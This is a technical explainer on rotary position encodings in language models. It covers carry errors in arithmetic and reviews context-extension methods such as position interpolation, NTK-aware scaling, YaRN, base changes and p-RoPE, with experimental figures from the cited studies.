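The errors occur where the theory predicts, but guessing would give only 50 per cent in the last two rows, so Mistral and Gemma must have some information about the units. The theory's close match with overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4 per cent accuracy by treating all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95 per cent. The models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent.

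Mistral's results count against the explanation that a model might fail on sums like 47 + 55, which is barely over 100, because it represents size only roughly. When the tens digits add up to 8 and the units carry, the last two digits total between 90 and 98, which is just as close to 100. Mistral made no mistakes on the sums in which only the units carry, and about a fifth of those would be of this kind if the digits were evenly sampled.

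Llama 3 8B had no trouble with any of these sums because it writes a three-digit answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit numbers, which take two tokens each. It handled 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds digits carry directly into the thousands. But its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and carry into the next token only because of a carry from the tens. Llama handles the same kind of carry when it stays within one token.

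In the six-digit test, a rough estimate of size is harder to rule out. In the difficult sums, the lower halves of the numbers add up to between 1,000 and 1,098, just enough to carry. In the sums without carries, they add up to at most 888. Slow waves that are too imprecise near 1,000 could therefore cause the same errors as looking one digit ahead.

Adding more numbers also makes carries harder to predict. With four operands, the carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums don't determine it. Mistral's accuracy on complete answers fell from 93 per cent with two three-digit numbers to 20 per cent with five. The one-digit rule doesn't fully explain the decline with many operands, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such sums are rare in the training data.

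All three models are small by current standards and had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. A model that first writes out the columns from right to left doesn't need to look ahead.

### Why long sums fail

Llama's errors on six-digit sums don't come from numbers exceeding the periods of its code. The easy and difficult sums both use familiar number tokens below 1,000, and each token has the same periodic code in either set. If the model misses the carry in 111,382 + 111,634, it answers 222,016 instead of 223,016, which is off by exactly 1,000. A code that repeated every 1,000 steps could produce the same error, but that wouldn't explain why the errors occur mainly when the hundreds digits add up to 9.

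Misaligned digits don't cause these errors either, because the operands and answers all have six digits and split into tokens at the same place. Misalignment matters more when the numbers differ in length. In Singh and Strouse's comma tests, correcting the alignment removed about nine tenths of GPT-3.5's errors, so misalignment caused far more of that model's errors than carries could have.

Carries should cause a gradual decline as numbers get longer. Between two three-digit tokens, the digits that decide the carry add up to 9 in about a tenth of random sums. If the model guesses each time, it loses about 5 per cent of its answers at each boundary. An 18-digit number in Llama's format has six tokens and five boundaries, which gives an expected accuracy of

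$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Barman and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 1B model on numbers of up to 15 digits. Even with added Fourier features, it solved only about 0.1 per cent of sums with 18 or 19 digits. One-digit lookahead can't explain such a steep fall. More likely causes are the extra tokens and longer answers, neither of which appeared in the model's arithmetic training.

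## Rescaling positions and frequencies in trained models

RoPE's angles come from a formula rather than learned weights, so a developer can change them after training. If unseen phases cause the failures on long texts, shrinking the angles until they fall inside the trained range should prevent those failures. Several methods do this, differing in which pairs they slow down and by how much.

The example below uses Llama 2's settings, with a head dimension of 128 and a base of 10,000, and extends the context from the training length of 4,096 tokens to 16,384. Without rescaling, the slowest pair would rotate up to 108 degrees, four times the 27 degrees it covered in training.

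### Position interpolation

The simplest method is position interpolation, which divides every position by the ratio of the new length to the old one (4 in the example). Position 16,000 gets the angles of position 4,000, and position 5 gets those of position 1.25. The RoPE formula can compute angles for position 1.25 even though no token in training had that position. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, at about the same time as a blogger known as kaiokendev.

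Each pair now stays within the largest angle it reached in training, but neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart. The fastest pair advances by 14.3 degrees per token instead of 57.3, so the angles that a head learned to associate with the previous token now occur four tokens back.

Chen and colleagues support the method with a bound on attention scores. For a given query and key, write the score at distance $s$ as $a(s)$ and the height of pair $j$'s wave as $|h_j|$. Between two neighbouring whole-number distances, the score stays close to the straight line $a_{\text{lin}}(s)$ that joins its values there:

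$$|a(s) - a_{\text{lin}}(s)| \le \frac{d \max_j |h_j|}{32 \ln 10000} \approx \frac{d \max_j |h_j|}{295}$$

With $d = 128$, the deviation is at most 0.43 times the height of the tallest wave, $\max_j |h_j|$. For untrained distances, the upper limit used for the score is at least $2d \max_j |h_j|$, about 600 times the limit on the deviation.

That ratio overstates the difference, because one bound limits the deviation from a line and the other limits the size of the whole score. The sum of 64 waves also can't exceed 64 times the largest amplitude, which is a quarter of the limit that Chen and colleagues use for untrained distances. They also fitted a sum of waves to random points and found that it stayed within about 1 of zero up to 2,048 tokens but exceeded 8,000 beyond that. Such a curve needs very large waves that cancel inside the range. When they penalised large waves in the fit, the values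 outside the range stayed comparable to those inside.

The experiments are more convincing. The original LLaMA 7B, trained on lengths of up to 2,048 tokens, had a perplexity on books of 7.2 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096. Interpolating positions without fine-tuning gave perplexities of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, these fell to 7.12 and 7.05. A version extended to 32,768 tokens reached 6.77 at that length after 1,000 steps. It could also retrieve a passkey from anywhere in the text, by a lenient standard that required only 20 per cent success.

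Fine-tuning without interpolation worked far less well. After 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, the model's perplexity at that length was 7.69, so it no longer broke down, but it could retrieve a passkey from no more than 2,560 tokens back.

Interpolation also made the models worse at some short tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 64.7 per cent in the version extended to 32,768 tokens. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy fell only from 78.9 to 77.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may depend more on exact word order.

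### Slowing only the slow pairs

In a longer text, the fast pairs don't rotate to any new individual angles, so there is little reason to slow them. Two methods that build on this first appeared in online posts by a developer called bloc97, and *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes both in full.

NTK-aware scaling raises the base. (The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory that suggests networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs lack high frequencies.) For an extension by a factor $s$, the new base is

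$$b' = b \cdot s^{d/(d-2)} = 10000 \cdot 4^{128/126} \approx 40{,}900$$

This slows pair $i$ by a factor of $4^{i/63}$. The fastest pair keeps its speed, pair 32 turns about half as fast, and the slowest pair turns a quarter as fast, as it does in position interpolation.

The drawback is that the slow pairs, except the slowest, are not slowed enough. In the example, 17 of the 18 pairs that don't complete a full turn in training slow down by less than a factor of 4, so at 16,384 tokens they rotate past the angles they reached in training.

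NTK-by-parts avoids the overshoot by treating each pair according to $r_i$, the number of turns it completes within the training length. The new speed is

$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma_i)\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\theta_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} 0 & r_i < 1 \\ (r_i - 1)/31 & 1 \le r_i \le 32 \\ 1 & r_i > 32 \end{cases}$$

Peng and colleagues chose the thresholds of 1 and 32 turns by experiment on Llama models. In the example, the 21 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 18 slowest turn at a quarter of their original speed, and the 25 in between are slowed by intermediate amounts.

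| Method | Pair 0, degrees per token | Pair 32, degrees per token | Pair 48, degrees at 16,384 tokens | Pair 63, degrees at 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 0.57 | 939 | 108 |
| Position interpolation | 14.3 | 0.14 | 235 | 27 |
| NTK-aware | 57.3 | 0.28 | 326 | 27 |
| NTK-by-parts | 57.3 | 0.22 | 235 | 27 |
| Largest angle in training | | | 235 | 27 |

We can use the overshoot to predict where NTK-aware scaling should fail if unseen phases are the cause. For the first LLaMA 7B, we calculated from the formulas the length at which some pair first passes its trained angles. The table compares this length with the perplexities that Peng and colleagues measured on mathematical papers without fine-tuning. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

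| Factor | Overshoot begins (tokens) | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.08 | 5.97 | | | |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4.27 | 3.84 | over 10 | | |
| 8 | 7,900 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.24 | over 10 | |
| 16 | 12,400 | 5.23 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 6.85 | over 10 |

At every factor, perplexity stays roughly level or improves up to about the predicted length and then rises. The test lengths are too far apart to locate the failures precisely, but unseen phases should produce this pattern.

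Position interpolation keeps positions within the training range, but it did worse at large scaling factors. Without fine-tuning, its perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.36 at a factor of 2, 7.09 at a factor of 4 and over 100 at a factor of 16. These texts are no longer than those in training, so the higher perplexity must come from spacing the positions more closely.

### YaRN and the attention temperature

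YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with a change to the softmax. It divides every attention score by a temperature $t$, given by

$$\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$$

At a factor of 4, this formula multiplies the scores by 1.3. Peng and colleagues found it by looking for the lowest perplexity in LLaMA models of four sizes, and Wertheimer and colleagues later used the same correction with RoPE-ID.

The correction counteracts the dilution of attention in longer contexts. A token that scores 5 points above all others gets 3.5 per cent of the attention among 4,096 tokens but only 0.9 per cent among 16,384. Multiplying the scores by 1.3 raises the difference to 6.5 points and the token's share to 3.8 per cent.

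The next table shows LLaMA 7B's perplexity at an extension factor of 16, before and after 400 steps of fine-tuning.

| Method | 2,048, before | 8,192, before | 32,768, before | 2,048, after | 8,192, after | 32,768, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 4.64 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 5.23 | 5.22 | over 10 | 4.39 | 3.73 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | over 10 | 4.14 | 3.62 | 2.81 |
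| YaRN | 4.61 | 4.18 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 3.30 | 2.77 |

NTK-by-parts and YaRN use identical angles, but YaRN also applies a temperature to attention, and before fine-tuning only YaRN works at 32,768 tokens. Keeping the slow pairs inside their trained range is therefore not enough at this scaling factor. The temperature also lowers perplexity at 2,048 tokens, from 6.04 to 4.61, where attention is spread over no more tokens than in training, so countering dilution can't be its only effect. It probably also offsets some side effect of the interpolation.

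A comparison of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B supports the view that unseen phases contribute to failure beyond the training range. Peng and colleagues trained the first version with a scaling factor of 16 on texts of about 64,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 2.42 at 65,536 tokens but over 10 at 131,072. They made the second version by training the first for another 200 steps at a factor of 32, on texts of the same length. Its perplexity at 131,072 tokens was 2.37, and it retrieved passkeys across that length with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Neither version had trained on texts that long, but between 65,536 and 131,072 tokens the slow pairs reach unseen phases only at the lower factor.

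At a scaling factor of 16, all four methods lowered LLaMA 7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Accuracy fell from 35.7 per cent to 25.9 with fine-tuned position interpolation, 27.7 with NTK-aware scaling, 32.7 with NTK-by-parts and 30.0 with YaRN. Some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of books. Dynamic scaling is one way to protect performance on short texts. It recalculates the factor from the current length of the text and leaves the angles unchanged until the text exceeds the training length.

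### Range against resolution

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, offer a theory of when rescaling should work. They measure how well a pair with speed $\theta$ separates a token at distance $r$ from one at distance zero by the contrast

$$D_\theta(r) = 1 - \cos(\theta r)$$

The contrast grows until the pair has made half a turn and then shrinks, so a single pair can rank distances only up to $\pi/\theta$, which is its range. Its resolution is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen level, for example the level after a quarter turn, at $\pi/(2\theta)$. Slowing the pair lengthens both distances by the same factor. Position interpolation by 4 increases pair 32's range from 314 to 1,257 tokens and its quarter-turn distance from 157 to 628 tokens.

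Suppose that the information a task needs lies at distances of up to $W$ tokens. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie prove that among all speeds whose range covers $W$, the one with the highest average contrast over the relevant distances is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

The constant $\pi$ comes from requiring one pair to cover the whole width by itself. In a real model, other pairs can resolve the ambiguity. If the relevant distances are spread evenly, the average contrast keeps rising until $\theta$ reaches about $4.5/W$. In both calculations, the best speed is inversely proportional to the width.

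To test this, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie built sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks whose numbers share a hidden value of +1 or −1. A small two-layer network had to output the number 16 places back. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 numbers, the network relied on slower pairs. Its average speed fitted $3.02/B$ for blocks of length $B$, close to the predicted $\pi/B$. This is a little odd, because a perfect solution would use only the number 16 places back, whatever the block length. But the networks trained for only 200 steps and may have learned to average over the block instead.

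A second experiment used synthetic maths word problems. Language models trained on ten-operation problems, where the solution depends on text further back, used slower pairs than models trained on two-operation problems.

### Dependencies that stretch and dependencies that don't

Position interpolation makes a token at distance 400 look as a token at distance 100 did in training. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie show that this costs nothing, by their measure, if the relevant distances in the longer text are also four times as long. If $U(\theta, W)$ is the average contrast for dependencies of width $W$, then for any stretching factor $\alpha$

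$$U(\theta/\alpha,\ \alpha W) = U(\theta, W)$$

If the relevant distances stay where they were, interpolation points the model to the wrong place.

A retrieval task shows both outcomes. The network receives eight pairs of items and labels, followed by a query whose answer is the label in the fifth pair. During training, attending to the middle and attending eight tokens back are the same behaviour. With 16 pairs and unchanged angles, the trained network still attended about eight tokens back, to the thirteenth pair. With interpolation by 2, its attention moved towards the middle, near the ninth pair. Whether interpolation helps therefore depends on which rule the tester intended.

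Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measured how much information one token in natural language gives about another at each distance. They compared tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes, since a larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, and found curves of similar shape. They conclude that language is approximately self-similar, meaning that dependencies in long texts resemble stretched versions of those in short ones.

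This can be true of only part of language. An adjective is as close to its noun in a novel as it is in a note. Such local dependencies don't stretch with the length of the text, which would explain why it helps to leave the fast pairs unchanged. Changing the tokenizer also tests only a modest amount of stretching, while the extension methods stretch by a factor of 4 or 16.

Arithmetic is an extreme case, because lengthening a list of sums adds more sums without moving the digits within each sum further apart. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie gave Llama 2 7B long lists of problems with numbers of up to five digits. Without interpolation, the model did well on lists of up to 4,096 tokens and failed on longer ones. With interpolation, it got some answers right on the longer lists but was less accurate at every length it had handled before.

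| Angles | Perplexity, first 2,048 tokens | 2,048–4,096 | 4,096–8,192 | 8,192–16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Interpolated by 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | |
| Interpolated by 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

With interpolation by 4, the model's perplexity on the answers alone was about 16 at 16,384 tokens, which is worse than the 10 it would get by guessing each digit at random, even though interpolation looks like a great improvement at that length.

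Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie contrast these figures with the nearly constant perplexity that Chen and colleagues reported on books. That comparison isn't fair, because Chen's models had been fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. But the contrast also appears without fine-tuning. When Peng and colleagues interpolated Llama 2 7B by a factor of 2 without fine-tuning it, its perplexity on mathematical papers at 2,048 tokens rose only from 4.00 to 4.30. The same change raised the arithmetic figure from 2.09 to 5.26.

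### Angles between the trained ones

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that interpolation, which is meant to remove unseen angles, also creates some. Pair 22 in the example turns 2.4 degrees per token and needs almost exactly 149 tokens for a full turn. Within 4,096 tokens it therefore keeps returning to the same 149 or so angles and leaves gaps between them. If interpolation halves its speed, every second position lands in a gap, whereas keeping the original speed adds no new angles.

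Wu, Gu and colleagues divide each pair's circle into 360 intervals and count how often training positions fall into each. For every pair, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare these counts with those that would result from interpolating or from leaving the speed unchanged. They interpolate a pair only if doing so changes the distribution clearly less than leaving its speed unchanged.

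They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with the same extension as in the example, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, after 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy (%) on RULER.

| Method | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position interpolation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| YaRN | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.7 |
| Choice by distribution | 78.7 | 75.6 | 71.8 |

The new method outperforms the other two extension methods at every length, but the gaps between trained angles are a doubtful explanation. Any angle in pair 22's gaps is within about 1.2 degrees of a trained one, and the attention score changes smoothly with the angle. Yet the divergence penalises an angle in a narrow gap as heavily as one 80 degrees outside the trained range. With only 90 intervals, each 4 degrees wide, such gaps disappear from the count, but the method's score on a set of real long documents changed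 only from 31.15 to 31.06. The advantage may come from interpolating fewer pairs, since the method leaves half of them at their original frequency.

### Learned frequencies

All these methods adjust speeds that the designers of RoPE fixed in advance. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the speeds during training. Each pair gets one extra learned number $\alpha_i$, which changes its speed to $e^{\alpha_i}\theta_i$ in every layer and head. In models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, this gave slightly better predictions than RoPE. At the largest size, RoPE would need 3.4 per cent more computation to match LeRoPE.

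The fast pairs stayed close to their original speeds, while the slowest almost stopped turning. One pair of intermediate speed came to dominate the positional part of the attention score. Removing it from the largest model raised the loss by 0.76, compared with at most 0.07 for any other pair. The dominant pair's period was about 2.2 times the training length, so the pair made slightly less than half a turn over that length. Its speed multiplied by the training length was between 2.7 and 3.1 in six runs on web text. The rule of Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie would give $\pi$ for this product if the relevant distances extended over the whole training text.

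In the largest model, which trained on 2,048 tokens, the dominant pair has a period of 4,170 tokens. It lowers the scores of tokens up to half a period back, about 2,085 places. Beyond that distance, the pair reaches phases that never occurred in training and raises the scores instead. As a result, LeRoPE models break down more sharply than RoPE models on longer texts.

Karypis and colleagues then interpolated only this pair, leaving the other 31 unchanged, which prevented the breakdown. Over the first 4,096 tokens of longer documents, perplexity beyond the training length was 8.97, compared with 8.78 for LeRoPE and 8.86 for RoPE when each used the full YaRN recipe. Few experiments connect a failure so directly to a particular unseen phase. The result may not carry over to ordinary models, because their slow pairs still turn and the RoPE models in this study had several weaker pairs instead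 of a dominant one.

### Grouped positions

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, avoid fractional positions altogether. Their method leaves the most recent 2,048 tokens exactly as they were. For tokens further back, it divides positions by a whole number $G$ and rounds down:

$$f(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{G} \right\rfloor, \qquad G = \max\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{L}{L_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil\right)$$

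Here $L$ is the current length of the text. In the example, $G$ is 4 when the text reaches 16,384 tokens, so positions 10,000 to 10,003 all become 2,500. Every distance the model computes is then a whole number that occurred in training. On texts within the training length, $G$ is 1 and the positions stay the same. An earlier method, Self-Extend, also groups positions but fixes the group size in advance.

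The table gives accuracy (%) on RULER without fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B was trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, and the larger Qwen3 model has a native context length of 256,000.

| Model and text length | Unchanged | YaRN | Dynamic NTK | Self-Extend | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 64k | 0.0 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128k | 0.0 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128k | 3.0 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
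| Qwen3-30B, 1 million | 26.8 | 57.7 | 53.0 | not tested | 64.0 |

Llama 3's accuracy with Jet-Long still falls by 14 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, although no distance is new to the model. Coarser groups and dilution are both possible reasons, and Tang and colleagues say their method doesn't address dilution. With unchanged angles, the larger Qwen3 model scored 74.7 at its native length and 67.2 at twice that length, a smaller drop than a simple account of unseen phases would suggest.

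When Tang and colleagues removed the exact window and grouped nearby tokens too, two Qwen3 models scored less than 5 per cent at 64,000 tokens or more. Adding an exact window of only 256 tokens raised the 4B model's score at 64,000 tokens from 4.1 to 76.7 per cent. The distances were in the trained range in both cases, so the model evidently needs precise positions for nearby tokens but only rough ones for the rest.

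In the smallest Qwen3 model, grouping also scored higher for tokens outside the window than slowing the pairs as YaRN does, by 7.0 points at 64,000 tokens and 4.3 at 128,000. At 128,000, however, YaRN's approach scored higher on four of the 13 tasks, possibly because rounding erases the order of tokens within a group.

### What rescaling reveals about the cause

The success of position interpolation doesn't by itself rule out repetition, because dividing every speed by 4 also makes every period four times as long. Jet-Long is a better test because it lengthens no period and makes some distances share a code. At position 16,383 in the example, a token 2,049 places back gets a distance of 512, the same as a token 512 places back. If repeated codes made models fail, Jet-Long should do badly, but it outperforms most of the alternatives.

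Unseen phases are harder to separate from other effects that grow with the angles. In the noise theory of Du and colleagues, pairs that complete a turn within the text cause the trouble. The example has 55 such pairs at 16,384 tokens, and interpolation reduces them to 46, the same number as at 4,096. Smaller angles would also keep the clusters of queries and keys tighter, which should protect the attention sink. Both accounts therefore predict that rescaling helps. They don't explain as readily why NTK-aware scaling fails near the lengths at which slow pairs overshoot, or why two versions of Llama 2 with the same training length fail at different lengths.

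Interpolation can also work on position signals that aren't waves. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) examines models without a built-in position code, which develop their own position signal during training. Beyond the training length, this signal leaves its trained range and attention collapses. The proposed remedy stretches the learned signal over the longer text, which can bring it back into range, and inserts it into a single early layer.

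## Changing the base, clipping slow rotations and removing the encoding

If slow pairs fail because training never takes them around their whole circle, there are other possible remedies besides shrinking the angles. A developer can change RoPE's base so that the pairs turn faster or slower, stop the slow pairs from turning, or remove the rotations from a trained model. These changes also test the unseen-phase explanation, because it predicts which ones should help and up to what length.

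### The critical dimension

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, gave a name to the boundary between pairs that complete a turn in training and pairs that don't. Their critical dimension is the number of query and key coordinates whose waves complete at least one full turn within the training length $L$. Pair $n$ completes a turn if its period, $2\pi \cdot \text{base}^{2n/d}$, is no longer than $L$. Solving for $n$ and rounding up gives

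$$d_{\text{crit}} = 2\left\lceil \frac{d}{2} \log_{\text{base}} \frac{L}{2\pi} \right\rceil$$

For Llama 2, with 128 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096, the expression inside the brackets is 45.03. Rounding up gives 46 pairs, or 92 coordinates. The other 36 coordinates belong to the 18 slow pairs that never complete a turn.

Liu and colleagues then capped the positions used for those 36 coordinates, and no others, at 4,096. Attention scores varied much less at long distances, and the model extrapolated better. In another test, they deleted the 36 coordinates from every query and key of Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned the model on 4,096-token texts. The resulting model worked beyond 20,000 tokens, much further than one fine-tuned with all its coordinates.

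Another experiment multiplied attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text length, which counteracts dilution. This helped the trimmed model a great deal but did almost nothing for the untrimmed one. Dilution apparently became the main obstacle only once the slow pairs had been removed.

### Why larger and smaller bases both help

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B with a range of bases, keeping the training length at 4,096 tokens, and measured perplexity on books of up to 100,000 tokens. The original base of 10,000 gave the worst perplexity on long texts, and both larger and smaller bases improved it.

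Raising the base slows the slow pairs, so they need a longer text to reach the largest angles of their original training. Pair 46, the fastest of the unfinished pairs, gets there first and therefore sets the limit. Liu and colleagues place the limit for a new base $\beta$ at that pair's new period:

$$L_{\max} = 2\pi \cdot \beta^{\,d_{\text{crit}}/d} = 2\pi \cdot \beta^{0.72}$$

A base of 40,000 should work up to about 12,800 tokens and a base of 1,000,000 up to about 129,000. The formula slightly overestimates these limits, because pair 46 covered only 87 per cent of its circle in the original training. Counting only the angles that occurred lowers the second limit to about 112,000. With a base of 1,000,000 and fine-tuning on 16,000-token texts, the 7B model had a perplexity of 7.1 at 128,000 tokens and 76.8 at 256,000. It broke down between these lengths, as predicted, and both are many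 times longer than any text it had trained on.

A large base helps less when a model uses it from the start. Oka and colleagues trained small models with different bases from scratch on 512-token texts and measured their perplexity on longer texts.

| Base | 512 tokens | 1,512 | 2,512 | 15,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 24.20 | 84.75 |
| 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | 84.45 | over 100 |
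| 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | 74.26 | over 100 |

The unseen-phase explanation accounts for the contrast with Llama 2. Llama 2 had already learned to use a wide range of angles before Liu and colleagues slowed its pairs. A model that starts with a base of 1,000,000 sees only a narrow range of angles in its slow pairs during training, and any text longer than those it was trained on produces angles outside that range.

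Lowering the base makes the slow pairs turn further during training. The slowest pair covers a quarter turn at a base of $2L/\pi$, a half turn at $L/\pi$ and a full turn at $L/2\pi$. For Llama 2 these bases are 2,608, 1,304 and 652. Training includes negative cosines after a quarter turn, rising cosines after a half turn and every angle after a full turn. Lowering the base from 10,000 to 8,000 hardly changed long-text perplexity. Perplexity improved moderately as the base fell to 2,608 and faster as it fell from there to 652.

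At a base of 500, perplexity rose smoothly with length, with no breaking point. After fine-tuning on 16,000-token texts, it was 9.5 at 128,000 tokens and 51.3 at a million. The logarithmic correction for dilution lowered the perplexity at a million tokens to 19.1, which means that much of the remaining rise does not come from unseen phases. Liu and colleagues suggested that such a model could extrapolate without limit.

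### Low perplexity without retrieval

Other results in the same study are evidence against small bases. The table shows how Llama 2 7B performed after fine-tuning at 4,096 tokens. In topic retrieval, the model has to recall a topic from a long conversation. The test texts are up to 16,000 tokens long. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier.

| Base | Topic retrieval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
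| 500 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| 652 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 47.7 |
| 40,000 | 14.7 | 47.3 |
| 160,000 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.0 | 46.3 |

With a base of 500, the retrieval score stayed at zero even after fine-tuning on 16,000-token texts, and the MMLU score fell to 28.8, not far above guessing.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* made this problem its main objection. In it, Men, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a base of 500 on 32,000-token texts. Perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, but the model failed to retrieve information from texts of 1,000 tokens, well within its original training length. They call this a superficial long-context ability. In their explanation, a small base makes the model concentrate on nearby tokens, which are enough to keep perplexity steady.

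Their theory asks how far away an attention head can still prefer a key that resembles its query to a random key. In each pair, a similar key's arrow starts out almost aligned with the query's, so at distance $m$ the rotation multiplies the pair's contribution by $\cos m\theta_i$. If all coordinates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the similar key's average lead over a random key is

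$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(m\theta_i)$$

With 64 pairs, the sum of cosines is 64 at distance zero. As distance grows, the fast pairs soon cancel each other out, so a positive sum depends on slow pairs whose cosines are still close to one. Men and colleagues require the sum to be non-negative at every distance up to the desired context length. This condition has no simple solution, so they searched numerically for the smallest base that satisfies it.

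| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 16,000 | 310,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

They evaluated the bound with Long-eval, which lists many similar lines, each with its own number, and tests whether a model can retrieve the number in one of them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B at 32,000 tokens with various bases. Perplexity was almost the same for all of them, but retrieval accuracy dropped markedly when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval.

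The clearest evidence against the idea that unseen phases alone explain failures of extrapolation comes from a two-billion-parameter model. Men and colleagues trained it from scratch on a trillion tokens, with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens. Its slowest pair completes a turn in less than 600 tokens, so training covered every pair's full circle several times. The model could still retrieve information only from roughly the last 500 tokens. The all-fast variant that Wertheimer and colleagues trained is also evidence against this idea, because it was poor at retrieval even within its training length.

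The direction of the bound is right, but its values are too strict. Llama 2's base of 10,000 is below the minimum of 27,000 for its 4,096-token context. For a base of 100, the sum turns negative at around 60 tokens, but the model retrieved information from much further back. In Liu and colleagues' topic-retrieval test, models fine-tuned on 16,000-token texts scored 35.3 with a base of 80,000 and 40.0 with 120,000, not far below the 41.3 scored with 1,000,000. The two smaller bases are well below the 310,000 that the bound requires.

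Men and colleagues point out that several layers together can carry information further than one layer. Trained heads also differ from the random vectors in the theorem. A head that puts most of its weight on the slowest pairs, as many in Gemma 7B do, can keep attending more to similar content over a longer distance.

### Two extensions without unseen angles

Men and colleagues also compared two ways of extending Llama 2 from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, both of which keep every slow pair within its trained angles. One raises the base to 5 million. The other divides the speeds of pairs 44 to 63 by eight and slows the faster pairs by smaller amounts. After training on 32,000-token texts, the model with the raised base scored 0.27 on Long-eval at 30,000 tokens, and the model with the slowed pairs scored zero.

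The methods differ in how far the slow pairs turn. At 30,000 tokens, pair 46 has turned about 26 degrees with the larger base and 287 degrees with the other method. Both angles occurred in the original training, but with the other method the cosines of several slow pairs have become small or negative, and the sum in the theorem falls below zero at many distances between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. Keeping to angles that occurred in training is therefore not enough if the slow pairs have to maintain a steady preference for content.

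### Stopping the slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, rely mainly on fast pairs, while slow pairs mostly carry content. Rotation is of little use to a head that matches content, and over long distances it disturbs the match. They therefore proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only a chosen share of the pairs, starting with the fastest. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that leaving the slowest 25 or 75 per cent of pairs unrotated lowered the validation perplexity of a two-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token context.

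Oka and colleagues applied p-RoPE to trained models without retraining them. The table gives perplexity on 4,096-token texts when different shares of the pairs rotate. The last column shows how far the fastest pair stopped in the 75 per cent condition would have turned, calculated from each model's base.

| Model | All pairs | 90% | 75% | 50% | Turn lost at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 | 235° |
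| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 | 235° |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 | 12° |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 | 7° |
| Phi-3 Small | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 | 7° |

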